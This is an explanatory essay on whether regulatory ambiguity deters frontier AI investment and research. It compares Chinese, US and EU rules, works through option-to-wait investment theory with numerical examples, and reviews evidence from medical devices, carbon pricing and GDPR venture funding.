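# Does Unclear Regulation Deter Frontier AI Research? China, the United States, Europe and Countries Still Writing Their Rules

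## What do regulatory ambiguity and frontier AI research mean here?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) spend very large sums on new models while governments are still deciding how to regulate them. China, the European Union (EU) and the United States have issued rules on AI since 2021. The EU has since postponed part of its law, and the United States has withdrawn a federal order and drafted new bills. A common claim is that unclear law deters investors and researchers from the most advanced work, perhaps more than strict law does. Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, call such uncertainty "far more disruptive to innovation than regulation itself". Much of their evidence comes from other fields, such as medical devices and nanomedicine, so it is unclear whether the claim holds for frontier AI companies.

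The claim concerns decisions such as whether a company should start a large training run, the computation in which a model learns from data. The company must reserve chips and electricity well before it has anything to sell, and it cannot recover most of that money if a government later forbids the release. In September 2026, an American company making this decision also had to consider a draft Senate bill without knowing whether Congress would pass it. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

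The sums at stake are unusual even for large firms. The American developer Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. Not all of the computing power is for research, since developers also need it to run finished models for customers.

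### Frontier AI and its legal tests

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, from writing software to answering medical questions. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may not be there now. Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "most capable", and they have chosen different tests.

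The usual threshold for frontier AI is a count of the arithmetic operations used in training. California's SB 53, a 2025 law archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and counts later adjustments to the model as well as the original run. The EU's threshold for its most demanding duties on general-purpose models is 10^25, a tenth of California's. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes that figure as a reported compromise between factions that wanted 10^24 and 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore exceed the EU's threshold but not California's.

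Under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), US federal officials instead use a classified process to test how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would regulate the large companies that develop models rather than the models themselves.

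These choices affect how clear the law is. A developer can estimate before training how many operations it will take, but cannot know how an unfinished model will score on a secret test. The order partly remedies this by letting developers ask the government about a model that is still under development. California's SB 53 addresses the same difficulty differently. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them.

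Frontier AI research covers designing, training and testing such models, but not offering them to the public. Some laws make the same distinction. Chun and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act exempts models that developers use only for research before placing them on the market. California's SB 53 separates research from release less clearly. Anyone who has begun training a large enough model is a "frontier developer" under the law, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally.

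### Four kinds of ambiguity

Regulatory ambiguity is doubt about whether a rule will come, what it means, how officials will enforce it or whether it will last. Vinals Musquera and Brennen define regulatory uncertainty more narrowly, as a lack of clarity about what the rules are and how officials will apply or enforce them. Their argument nonetheless relies on cases where firms cannot predict future policy, so the wider definition fits the claim better. An example of each kind:

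- Whether a rule will come: the Senate draft of September 2026 might become law, die or change beyond recognition.
- What an existing rule means: European law obliges developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes legal uncertainty about which incidents that covers.
- How officials will use their discretion: a developer cannot see the classified process that decides whether Executive Order 14409 applies to its model.
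- Whether a rule will last: President Biden's order of October 2023 compelled some developers to notify the government before training, and President Trump rescinded it at the start of his term, as Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* recounts.

Doubt about what a rule means is the easiest kind to measure. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) reports that the appliedAI Institute for Europe examined more than 100 AI systems and could not determine for 40% of them whether they fell into the AI Act's "high-risk" category. That category concerns uses of AI in areas such as medical diagnosis and has little to do with training a frontier model, and people sometimes draw broader conclusions from the figure than it supports.

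Discretion is harder to measure because the problem is what officials might do with powers they already have. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that Anthropic told prospective investors its stance on AI safety could expose it to "disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list even remote risks in IPO filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic changed any plans.

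Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft on federal preemption, which means a national law overriding state laws on the same subject. A developer preparing to comply with a state law would not know whether Congress will pass the draft or, if it does, what will happen when the three years end.

The kinds of ambiguity also call for different remedies. A regulator can settle the meaning of a term by publishing guidance, and a company can pay lawyers for an informed guess in the meantime. Neither helps much when the uncertainty is about the next election or a security agency's next decision.

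### Strict law and unclear law

Stringency is how much a rule requires or forbids. It is separate from clarity, since strict and lenient rules can each be clear or vague. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Clear | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | A duty to submit a service to the regulator before public release, with published criteria (China's filing rules, at least on paper) | An order to cut off access to a model, without detailed reasons (the US directive of June 2026) |
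| **Light** | A duty to publish safety plans once training passes a stated number of operations (California's SB 53) | A voluntary government review of models that pass a secret threshold (Executive Order 14409) |

These placements are rough. SB 53 has a clear threshold, and an analysis for the California Assembly calls the law "very light-touch", but its future is uncertain while Congress considers preemption. China's placement depends on how predictably its regulator handles filings in practice.

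A country can also change cells quickly. Within a month, the United States went from light and unclear regulation to strict and unclear regulation, and most of the way back. Executive Order 14409 stated that its provisions on frontier models should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the government used an export control, a limit on giving foreign countries or foreign nationals access to a technology, against two Anthropic models. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A company notice reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the government had lifted the controls by 30 June.

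Anyone testing the claim has to separate how clear rules are from how strict they are, and the people making it often do not. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, describes executives at frontier AI companies complaining after the June events that the improvised federal regime was worse than anything Biden had proposed. That regime was also strict enough to have just taken two models off the market, so it is unclear from the complaint whether the executives minded the lack of clarity or the loss of the product.

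### Three types of regime

Comparisons between countries usually start from simplified types of regulation. In a prescriptive regime, the state sets specific duties in advance. A market-driven regime leaves most choices to companies and relies on competition, contracts and lawsuits after harm occurs. In a framework in formation, the government has promised, drafted or adopted its main rules, but they are not yet settled in practice. This last type describes a stage of rulemaking, so a country can be both in formation and prescriptive.

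China is the standard example of a prescriptive regime. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison with the United States by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, describes a state that adapts its legal rules before harm occurs, directs investment, and uses filing to influence both the training data and the output of AI services. To file, a company submits a generative AI service to the internet regulator before offering it to the public. Chun and colleagues think the usual picture is too simple. They call China a hybrid, in which officials, academics and companies work out the rules over several rounds while provinces compete for economic growth.

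The same two comparisons place the United States near the market-driven end. Jernite and colleagues point to voluntary commitments and to litigation after the fact. They add that the federal government has more direct influence as a large customer, because a few companies control access to the leading models and a contract dispute or a security designation against one of them can disrupt the whole sector. The country also has AI statutes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. The term "market-driven" fairly describes where most decisions are made, but it is little help in judging how predictable the government is.

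The EU is prescriptive on paper. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, assigns duties by level of risk, but much of it remains unsettled in practice. This is partly by design. Chun and colleagues say the drafters left many details vague so that regulators could adapt them to new technology. In 2024 they still described the European framework as relatively stable compared with the American one. Since then, EU institutions have moved the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to an article in the Observer. The duties on general-purpose models, which matter more for frontier developers, took effect in August 2025, with enforcement due a year later, so for these developers the EU is further along than headlines about the delay suggest.

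### What "deter" could mean

The word "deter" hides at least six possible effects, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others:

- money raised from investors
- computing power bought or reserved
- models trained
- models released, and in which countries
- the places where companies and researchers do the work
- the research questions they choose

All of these are imperfect measures of research. Vinals Musquera and Brennen warn that spending on research and development may reflect the cost of complying with rules, and that patent counts vary by industry. In AI, a company's computing budget also combines spending on experiments with spending on serving customers. The choice of research questions is probably the hardest to observe, because there is no record of projects that nobody starts.

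Release is the easiest to count, but it can differ sharply from the rest. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, 11% reached the EU late or not at all, and 7% reached the United Kingdom late or not at all. The companies had already trained these models, so the figures are not direct evidence of whether less research happened.

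A block on release can still affect research later by reducing a company's funding. Lost sales leave less to spend on the next training run, and investors may offer less if they expect further interruptions. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a federal ban on agency use of its models and a Pentagon blacklisting may cause "material revenue losses", and that measures like the June export restrictions could recur (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Customers may react before any block occurs. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand warned that buyers abroad "will plan around that uncertainty" by delaying their use of American models (Fortune, 2026).

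Both are forecasts, and one comes from an interested party. The size of the effect also depends on a company's cash reserves. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it, so losing a few weeks of sales would not necessarily have forced it to cancel any experiments. A start-up that depends on one product and its next round of funding would be far less able to absorb such a loss.

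## Why might unclear law make a company wait, and why might it hurry?

A company that cannot tell what the law will require can wait to invest until it knows more, or it can move quickly while nothing forbids the project. Economists have explanations for both responses. Which one applies depends mainly on whether the company could get its money back, how soon the law will become clear and how much the company would lose by being late.

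### The option to wait

The option to wait is the value of delaying a costly, hard-to-reverse investment until the investor knows more. Suppose a project costs 100 and will return 180 if a pending law is light or 60 if it is strict, with equal odds. The average return is 120, so investing now is worth 20. If the company waits a year to see the law and invests only if it is light, it has a 50% chance of gaining 80 a year from now. At a discount rate of 10%, waiting is worth 0.5 × 80 / 1.1 = 36.4. The company should therefore wait, even though the project already looks profitable.

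Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, expressed this choice as a rule. A company should invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that the investment will prove a mistake, multiplied by the resulting loss. In the example, delay costs 3.6 on average, because the company receives its gain a year late. Delay also avoids a 50% chance of losing 40, an expected loss of 20. Waiting is therefore better by 16.4 on average. With these returns, the company would wait whenever it put the chance of a strict law above about 15%.

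The company has a reason to wait because the news might be bad. If the possible returns were 200 and 40, the average would still be 120, but waiting would be worth 45.5. Bernanke showed that this effect does not depend on a dislike of risk, since even an investor who enjoys gambling gains from seeing the answer first. The published version, Bernanke (1983), is the source of the Bad News Principle, that only the severity of possible bad news affects willingness to invest today. Good news is irrelevant in Bernanke's model because delay adds a fixed amount to building costs. In the worked example, a larger return under a light law also makes delay more expensive, but that return would have to reach 540 before the company invested at once.

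Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) developed the theory for new products and hiring as well as factories and equipment. They compared an investment opportunity to a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy something later at a set price. A company that invests uses up its option, so the project's expected returns have to cover the value of that option as well as the project's cost.

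The company's reason to wait disappears if any of three conditions fails:

- **The spending is hard to reverse.** If the company could sell the project under a strict law and recover 95 of its 100, investing now would be worth 37.5, slightly more than waiting.
- **The doubt will end.** The company in the example would wait up to seven years for an answer, but not eight. If it expected no answer at all, it would have nothing to wait for and would invest now.
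- **Delay is cheap.** If a year's delay halved the gain from the project, waiting would be worth 18.2, less than the 20 from investing now.

A company that waits may still invest later. *Wait-and-See* (Stokey, 2013) models a firm that knows a tax change is coming but does not know the new rate. The firm stops investing for a time and saves up its projects, then carries out many of them together once it learns the rate. The boom is larger if the tax turns out to be low. If the change is far off, the firm does not pause immediately. *The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks* (Bloom, 2007) finds a similar pause and rebound in a model of how firms respond to sudden shocks such as wars and terrorist attacks. A fall in AI investment while a bill is pending could therefore be mostly postponed spending, and only figures from after the vote would show how much was lost.

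### Clear rules can deter more than unclear ones

The same project shows why clarity and stringency should be treated separately. Suppose the government settles the law today in a way that leaves the company a certain return of 120. Investing now is worth 20 and waiting a year is worth 18.2, so the company invests at once. The average return is the same as before, so removing the doubt accounts for the whole change. If the government instead settles on a strict law that leaves a certain return of 60, the law is just as clear but the company never invests.

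| Situation | Value of investing now | Value of waiting a year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of 180 or 60, no rival | 20 | 36.4 | Wait |
| Return of 180 or 60, but a late entrant earns only 120 under a light law | 20 | 9.1 | Invest now |
| Certain return of 120 | 20 | 18.2 | Invest now |
| Certain return of 60 | −40 | 0 | Never invest |

Vinals Musquera and Brennen's claim that uncertainty disrupts innovation more than regulation does therefore holds for only some rules. A clear and fairly demanding law that left a return of 105 would bring investment sooner than an unclear law with an average return of 120. But the unclear law would still lead to investment half the time, though a year late, which is more often than a clear and very strict law would.

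Bloom suggested that governments may do better to act decisively, and occasionally get a policy wrong, than to deliberate at length and create uncertainty. The example supports this advice if the quick decision leaves a return above 100, but if it leaves a return of 60, deliberation would have been better for investment.

The interests of the company and the public can also differ. With no rival, the company's opportunity is worth 36.4 under the unclear law and only 20 under the clear law that returns 120. The uncertainty makes the company delay but does not make it poorer, because it can still go ahead if the outcome is good and decline if it is bad. A company that lobbies for "clarity" may actually want the light version of the law.

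### When a rival may move first

The example so far assumes that the project will still be available a year later. Suppose instead that a rival may take the market, so that a late entrant earns only 120 under a light law. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 20 / 1.1 = 9.1, less than the 20 from investing now, so the company invests before it knows the law. Waiting is better only if a late entrant earns more than 144 under a light law, which is 80% of the original 180.

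Stokey's result has the same limit. The firm in that model can save up projects because nobody else can take them, as when it owns a plot of land. If several investors could take the same project immediately, they would compete to be first and the delay would disappear.

Mason and Weeds (2009), in *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption*, worked out what happens between the two extremes. In their model, two firms can each pay a fixed cost to enter a market whose size varies randomly, and the first to enter has it alone until the second follows. A firm with no rival waits until its income from the project reaches the ordinary break-even level multiplied by β/(β − 1), where β is above 1 and falls towards 1 as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 10% and no expected growth, the multiplier is about 1.6 when the market's annual volatility is 20% and about 2.4 when it is 40%. The multiplier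 has no upper limit, so enough uncertainty can delay a lone firm almost indefinitely.

Mason and Weeds proved that there is a ceiling on the income the first firm to enter a market requires before it invests, however uncertain the market becomes. They also proved that in some cases more uncertainty makes that firm invest earlier. The second firm still waits longer when uncertainty rises, so the first has the market to itself for longer, which makes being first more valuable.

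Mason and Weeds also found conditions under which the two firms do not race but hold back and then invest together. Greater uncertainty then delays both, as it would delay a firm with no rival. Racing does not necessarily make the firms richer, either. In the model, fear of losing the race leads one firm to enter as soon as leading is worth as much as following, so it gains no advantage by going first.

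### Other reasons to hurry

A company may also hurry because the future law might exempt products already on the market. In the example, investing now would be worth 80 if a project begun today were certain to escape the strict version of the law. A 28% chance of exemption would be enough to make the company invest at once.

The closest formal work is *Competitive equilibrium, investment runs, and renewable energy subsidies* (Maoz and Ruble, 2025), which models a competitive industry where costs rise once the market reaches a size that everyone knows in advance. In the model, many firms enter at once shortly before that point, much as American wind companies hurried to build before a tax credit expired. The rush is smaller when existing firms must also bear the new cost, but it does not disappear, because higher costs slow later entry and firms already in the market face fewer new competitors.

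Maoz and Ruble also found that the rush shrinks when firms are unsure how large the policy change will be. The rush is therefore mainly a response to rules that companies can predict. If AI developers hurried out products before a known date, that would be weak evidence that vague law speeds up investment. An exemption may also be worth less in AI than in energy, because a wind turbine produces electricity for decades, while a model can fall behind its competitors within a year and its replacement might not qualify.

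A large user base can also protect a company, because officials may hesitate to ban a service that millions of people and many businesses rely on. Launching early can therefore make a strict law less likely. In the example, the company would invest now if an early launch cut the chance of a strict law from 50% to below about 36%. This protection is uncertain, since the US government took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026, although only for a few weeks. Rapid growth can also attract the attention of regulators who would have ignored a smaller company.

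Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested, gives owners less reason to fear bad news. Suppose the owners put in 5 and borrow the other 95 without interest. Under a strict law they lose 5 and the lenders lose 35. Investing now is worth 37.5 to the owners, slightly more than waiting, although the project is no better than before. A careful lender would refuse these terms or charge for the risk. People harmed by an AI system can do neither, because they never agreed to bear the risk. If a court could award damages larger than everything the developer owns, the owners would have no financial reason to care how much larger. The incentive to invest early is strongest for a company with few assets, since a rich one could pay more of the damages itself.

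### How well the conditions fit frontier AI

Much of model development is easier to stop than the example implies. Developers can test an idea in small experiments before they pay for a large training run, and they can pause or cancel that run. Suppose the company facing a rival could keep up by spending 20 now and the other 80 in a year, after seeing the law. Under a strict law it would stop and lose only the 20. This plan is worth 25.5, more than investing everything now (20) or waiting (9.1). Such a developer would delay only the most expensive step, without slowing the rest of its research.

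Chips are also fairly easy to reuse. If a government blocks a new model, its developer can use the same chips to run older models for customers or train a different model, or it can rent them out. The electricity and computing time spent on the blocked model are gone, but the lessons from training it may help with the next one.

Data centres and multi-year computing contracts are much harder to reverse. A developer with commitments like Anthropic's owes the money whether or not it can release the model. It could try to resell the capacity, but a strict law would affect many developers at once, so they might all be selling when few wanted to buy. The option to wait should therefore affect these commitments most. But data centres take so long to build that a company that needs one in three years may have to order it before the legislature has decided anything.

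Some kinds of legal uncertainty are more likely to end than others. A developer waiting for a vote in Congress can expect an answer, though it may not know when. If an agency can restrict a model at its discretion, the developer may never get a final answer. By Bernanke's reasoning, uncertainty that nobody expects to end soon doesn't affect when a company invests. It can still stop a project by lowering the expected return, like any other lasting risk. The same applies to a rule that the next president may cancel, because by waiting for the rule to pass, the company learns little about the law it will face later.

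Delay is probably expensive for the leading developers, because several companies are working on similar models and customers can choose a newer one from a rival. Falling computing costs are a reason to wait, since the same model will be cheaper to train next year, but rivals will save too. The outcome in the example depends on how much a late developer loses, which is the hardest number to estimate. A company might keep more than 80% of the return if it could copy the leader's product within months, but not if it lost its customers and staff to the leader.

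Existing formal models of AI investment deal with doubts about things other than the law. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI could change the world economy, includes an optional uncertainty module. In it, a single imaginary planner decides how much the world should invest in AI without knowing how much work AI will be able to do. The planner gives a probability to each of several curves relating the computing power used in training to the share of work tasks that AI can automate. The curves are identical at first, but some later flatten while one continues to full automation. As training runs grow, the planner can rule out curves that no longer match the results. Until then, the doubt can reduce or delay investment, partly because the planner dislikes risk.

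The uncertainty in GATE is about technology, not law, which affects the result. The planner learns by building larger models and would learn nothing by waiting. A company can't learn how a legislature will vote by training a larger model, so it has more reason to wait. But some legal questions are like the technical ones, because a developer may learn how a regulator interprets a vague rule only by going ahead and submitting a model to the regulator.

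GATE also cannot model a race, because it has only one decision-maker. Epoch AI lists the lack of strategic behaviour among AI firms as one of its limitations. Users can cap large training runs to imitate regulation, but because the planner knows about the cap, this tests the effect of strict, unambiguous law.

### Why a startup and a leading lab can respond in opposite ways

Suppose a leading lab and a startup face the same pending law and the same costs. The lab can be first to market if it invests now, which is worth 20 to it. Waiting is worth only 9.1 because a rival would take its place, so the lab invests. The startup will enter the market late whenever it invests, and its return will be 120 under a light law and 60 under a strict one. It would lose 10 on average by investing now, while waiting is worth 9.1, so it waits.

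Nishide and Yagi (2013), in *Competition and the Bad News Principle in a Real Options Framework*, found a similar split in a model of two firms that know when conditions will change but not how, as before a presidential election. In their main example, the firm that invests second would enter once demand reached 2.55 after a good change, but would wait until it reached 5.42 after a bad one. As the date approaches, it waits for 5.42 even if the bad change is unlikely. The firm that invests first is this cautious only some of the time. As the date approaches, it becomes more willing to invest if the chance of good news is 75%, but less willing if the chance is 50%. The first firm is also more cautious when a second firm's arrival would cost it little.

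The two firms in that model differ only in which invests first. Differences in size and wealth can strengthen the contrast, because a leading lab has larger reserves to survive a strict law and may have enough users to influence what the law says.

Wealth can also make a company more likely to wait. A lab with profitable products has more to lose than a startup if a risky launch provokes a strict law that covers all of them. A startup with six months of cash cannot wait a year for the law to become clear, and its founders may prefer a gamble to certain closure. Its investors are freer to wait, because they can put their money into another industry in the meantime. The startup may therefore want to hurry but be unable to raise the money, which would look from outside like a decision to wait.

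Startups do not always hurry when the leading labs do. A startup that builds a specialised tool no large company wants to copy can wait without losing its market, as Stokey's firm can, and may do so even if it has plenty of cash. If most startups wait while the leading labs hurry, a country's total AI investment could rise while the law is unclear, even as fewer new companies get funding.

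## What has unclear regulation done in other industries?

In theory, unclear law can either slow investment or speed it up. There is little evidence from frontier AI so far, because few companies do this research and most of the laws are only a few years old. Economists have had longer to study medical devices, power generation, data protection and finance, where they can often compare hundreds of products or thousands of funding deals. Only a few of their studies separate the effects of unclear rules from those of strict ones.

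### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves, before companies can sell them. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device of its kind spent 34% longer in this review than the next one, a difference of 7.2 months. An earlier version, a chapter of Stern (2014), *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, covers 847 approved devices for which companies applied between 1977 and 2007. The FDA sorts devices into narrow product codes by design and function, and Stern compared the first device in each code with the first rival whose maker applied after that device was approved.

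New drugs showed the opposite pattern. Among 693 drugs, reviews were about 2% longer for each later place in the order of entry. Drug trials follow a standard sequence, so a company knows roughly what to submit. Devices vary so much that the FDA often has no settled test for a new kind of device. In 2002, Acorn Cardiovascular thought it was close to approval for a device that shrinks enlarged hearts, but the FDA recommended a larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

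A simpler explanation for the delay is that officials need more time to understand unfamiliar technology. Stern tested this with heart devices, because the FDA sometimes gives a new product code to a modified version of a familiar device. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses, in 1984. From 1997 it put some newer designs, such as a group with two electrodes in the heart, under separate codes. The first device under one of these new codes therefore used technology the FDA already knew.

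Stern sorted 183 heart devices into eight broad groups, such as pacemakers and stents, and estimated two effects at once. Being first in a product code added 5.3 months to the review, while being first in a whole group, when the technology was new to the FDA, had no measurable effect. Stern concluded that novelty mattered little and that uncertainty about procedure was the more likely cause of the delay. The evidence that novelty mattered little is weak, because eight groups can contain only about eight true pioneers, and the margin of error on their estimate is about 11 months in either direction. Unfamiliar technology could still cause a substantial delay.

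The evidence on procedure is more direct. The FDA sometimes publishes guidelines on what an application for a certain device should contain and how reviewers will judge it. In 2008 it did this for drug-eluting stents, small tubes that hold an artery open and release medicine, after receiving five applications and approving four. Stern compared 49 applications from before such guidelines with 15 from afterwards, across nine product codes. Average review times fell by 2.8 to 6.6 months, depending on the device. Stern then matched each application with two similar ones for heart devices that never received guidelines, and estimated a fall of 6.1 months, or 41%.

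That number may be too high. The FDA chose which devices to write guidelines for, and it may have chosen those it already understood well. The data may also be missing slow applications from after 2007, because they might still have been pending. Stern ended the main sample in 2007 for this reason. All 15 applications after the guidelines date from 2008 or later, so quick approvals may be overrepresented among them. Matching by year of application should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

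Stern's work is mainly about ambiguity, since pioneers and followers went through the same type of review. But officials may also demand more evidence from a pioneer, as they did from Acorn, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of ambiguity. The study measures time to release and covers only approved devices, so it doesn't show how much research companies gave up, including projects they abandoned.

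There is weak evidence that small companies were less likely to go first. Small private companies without a large parent made up 7% to 17% of pioneers and 14% to 23% of followers, depending on the definition. The difference was weakly significant for two of the three definitions. Stern estimated that the delay cost $6.7 million or more, about 7% of the average cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. A large manufacturer can absorb the cost of the delay more easily than a small one.

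A clear rule can also keep products off the market if it is strict enough. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studied what happened when the FDA, on its own initiative, moved 12 types of established medical device from Class III, the strictest class, to Class II. Daily-wear soft contact lenses were one of the 12. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence, and approval costs $75 million on average. For Class II, a company usually has to show only that its device is similar to one already on sale, at an average cost of $24 million.

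Rogers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. The three comparison groups were devices with a similar record before the change, devices for similar ailments, and devices that the FDA reclassified only later. Patents and submissions of new devices rose by at least 140% relative to these groups, and by more than 300% in the largest estimate. Smaller and less experienced companies increased their activity most.

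Submissions jumped as soon as the lighter rules took effect, and Rogers suggests that some companies had already finished products and were waiting for a cheaper way to bring them to market. Patents rose gradually and stayed high, which looks more like new research. Lighter rules therefore seem to have increased both releases and invention.

The direction of these results is more certain than their size. An earlier draft, Rogers (2023), put the increase at about 200%. In the newer version, moving devices from Class II to Class I, where a company generally only has to register its factory, raised patents by 62%, but the increase was not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison. Twelve device types are also a small sample, and the FDA chose them because experience had shown them to be less risky. All were established products, so the results are weak evidence about radically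 new technology.

Rogers's study is mainly about stringency. Some of the effect might come from clarity, because a company applying under Class II can look at a similar approved product. Neither study can show whether unclear rules or strict ones do more harm, because months of review can't be compared with numbers of patents. But Rogers's result is evidence against Vinals Musquera and Brennen's view that uncertainty does more harm than regulation, since a demanding procedure seems to have held back a lot of invention.

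Evidence from Europe is weaker. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, the case that delay under the EU's device rules reduces innovation "rested largely on self-report" until recently. One newer work it describes is an economic model in which a long regulatory review uses up part of a device's patent term. In that model, three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13%. The model concerns the length of the review, which would matter even if every step were clear.

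### Carbon rules and elections

Power companies faced a different problem when the EU launched its carbon market in 2005. A power station operates for decades, and its owner could not know what emission permits would cost over that time. The option to wait would suggest holding back. Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty*, carried out a case study covering 80% of the German power generation industry and found that companies did not necessarily postpone their investments. They identified three motives:

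- **Securing competitive resources:** a company invests early to obtain something that its rivals might otherwise take.
- **Leveraging complementary resources:** a company already has assets or skills that make the new investment worth more.
- **Alleviating institutional pressure:** a company wants to satisfy governments, the public or others whose approval it needs.

The first motive is fear that a rival will move first, and the second raises the return from investing now. Simple models of investment leave out the third because its benefit comes from being seen to act, regardless of the project's sales.

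Hoffmann and colleagues studied ambiguity without varying how strict the rules were. They had no comparison group of similar companies under settled rules, so they could not tell how much more the German companies would have invested if the law had been clear. Their finding shows that unclear law does not always cause delay, but not that delay is rare.

In *When Do Firms Invest Green?*, a study from the German ifo Institute, Dolls, Link and colleagues (2026) asked 830 German manufacturers how likely they were to invest in five imaginary projects that would cut their carbon emissions. The researchers randomly and separately varied the expected carbon price, from €50 to €200 per tonne, and the range of possible prices around it, from zero to plus or minus 100%. The expected price corresponds to how strict a regulation is, and the range to how unclear it is. Companies answered on an 11-point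 scale, which the researchers centred on zero.

Raising the expected price from €50 to €200 increased the average rating by 1.38 points. Widening the range around the expected price from zero to plus or minus 100% reduced the rating by 1.27 points, cancelling nearly all of that gain. Each percentage point of uncertainty had about the same effect as lowering the expected price by €1.40.

Companies that considered climate policy credible gave an average rating of 1.44, compared with 0.09 for those that did not. This gap of 1.35 points is about as large as the effect of the price. But Dolls and colleagues could not assign trust at random, and they describe the gap as an association. Companies that trust climate policy may also care more about the climate or have better green projects available. The companies that trusted the policy were also a small group, giving only 485 of the 3,360 ratings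 in this comparison.

Doubt about whether a rule will last may better explain another pattern. Companies that saw a high risk of the government reversing its carbon policy responded about half as strongly to a higher carbon price as those that saw a low risk. This is also an association, but it makes sense that a high price would matter less to a company that expects the government to abandon the policy.

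The experiment has two other limits. Companies rated imaginary projects, so their answers may differ from what they would do with their own money. The scenarios also did not specify when a company would learn the true carbon price, so a low rating could mean that the company wanted to wait for that information or that it disliked risk. Dolls and colleagues favour the first explanation, but their design cannot distinguish between the two.

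Bhattacharya, Hsu, Tian and Xu (2017), in *What Affects Innovation More*, compared the effects of policy and policy uncertainty on innovation, measured by patents from 43 countries. They used national elections to identify times of uncertainty. Which policy was in place made no difference on average, but innovation fell around elections, especially for influential inventions. This is probably the best support for the view that uncertainty matters more than the content of policy. But an election puts taxes, trade and public spending in doubt along with regulation, so the study cannot show how much of the fall was due to unclear regulation. An average across all policies could also hide large effects from a few strict rules, such as those Rogers studied.

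### Raising money under new rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how companies collect and use personal data. The EU enacted it in April 2016 and began to enforce it in May 2018, so researchers can compare what happened after each date. In the two years between, companies could read the law but had not seen regulators apply it.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* compared funding for new technology companies in the EU with funding in the United States and the rest of the world. After enforcement began in 2018, European companies completed fewer deals and raised less money. The effects were much smaller in the two years between enactment and enforcement. If doubt about the coming law had been the main deterrent, investors should have pulled back more during that period. The timing better fits compliance costs as the main deterrent,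 but it is not proof. Investors may have paid little attention before 2018, and some doubt must have continued afterwards, because much of a law's meaning becomes clear only as regulators and courts decide cases.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined which investors withdrew, using data on venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies in return for shares. The sample contained 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019, according to NBER's summary of the work, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025). After May 2018, the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to deals in the United States, and the amount invested fell by 13%. EU deals by European investors showed no statistically significant fall.

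The contrast suggests that compliance costs were only part of the problem. A European start-up has to obey the GDPR whoever funds it, so higher costs should have deterred both American and European investors. American investors may have found it harder to judge what the law required. They also began to rely more on European partners, with the share of European deals that included investors from both places rising by 37 percentage points. But an American fund has many other companies to invest in at home, so even a modest rise in costs might have been enough to turn it away from European start-ups.

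The American withdrawal eased over time, perhaps because investors learned how the law worked in practice, or because start-ups found cheaper ways to comply. The funding data don't show whether the law became less ambiguous or its strict rules became cheaper to follow.

The newest version of the study, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), also compares industries that depend heavily on data with industries that do not. In the data-dependent European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in relative terms. This comparison better accounts for events that affected all European start-ups at once, such as a change in the economy. However, it still does not separate the effect of ambiguity from that of stringency, and it counts funding deals, which are only an indirect measure of research.

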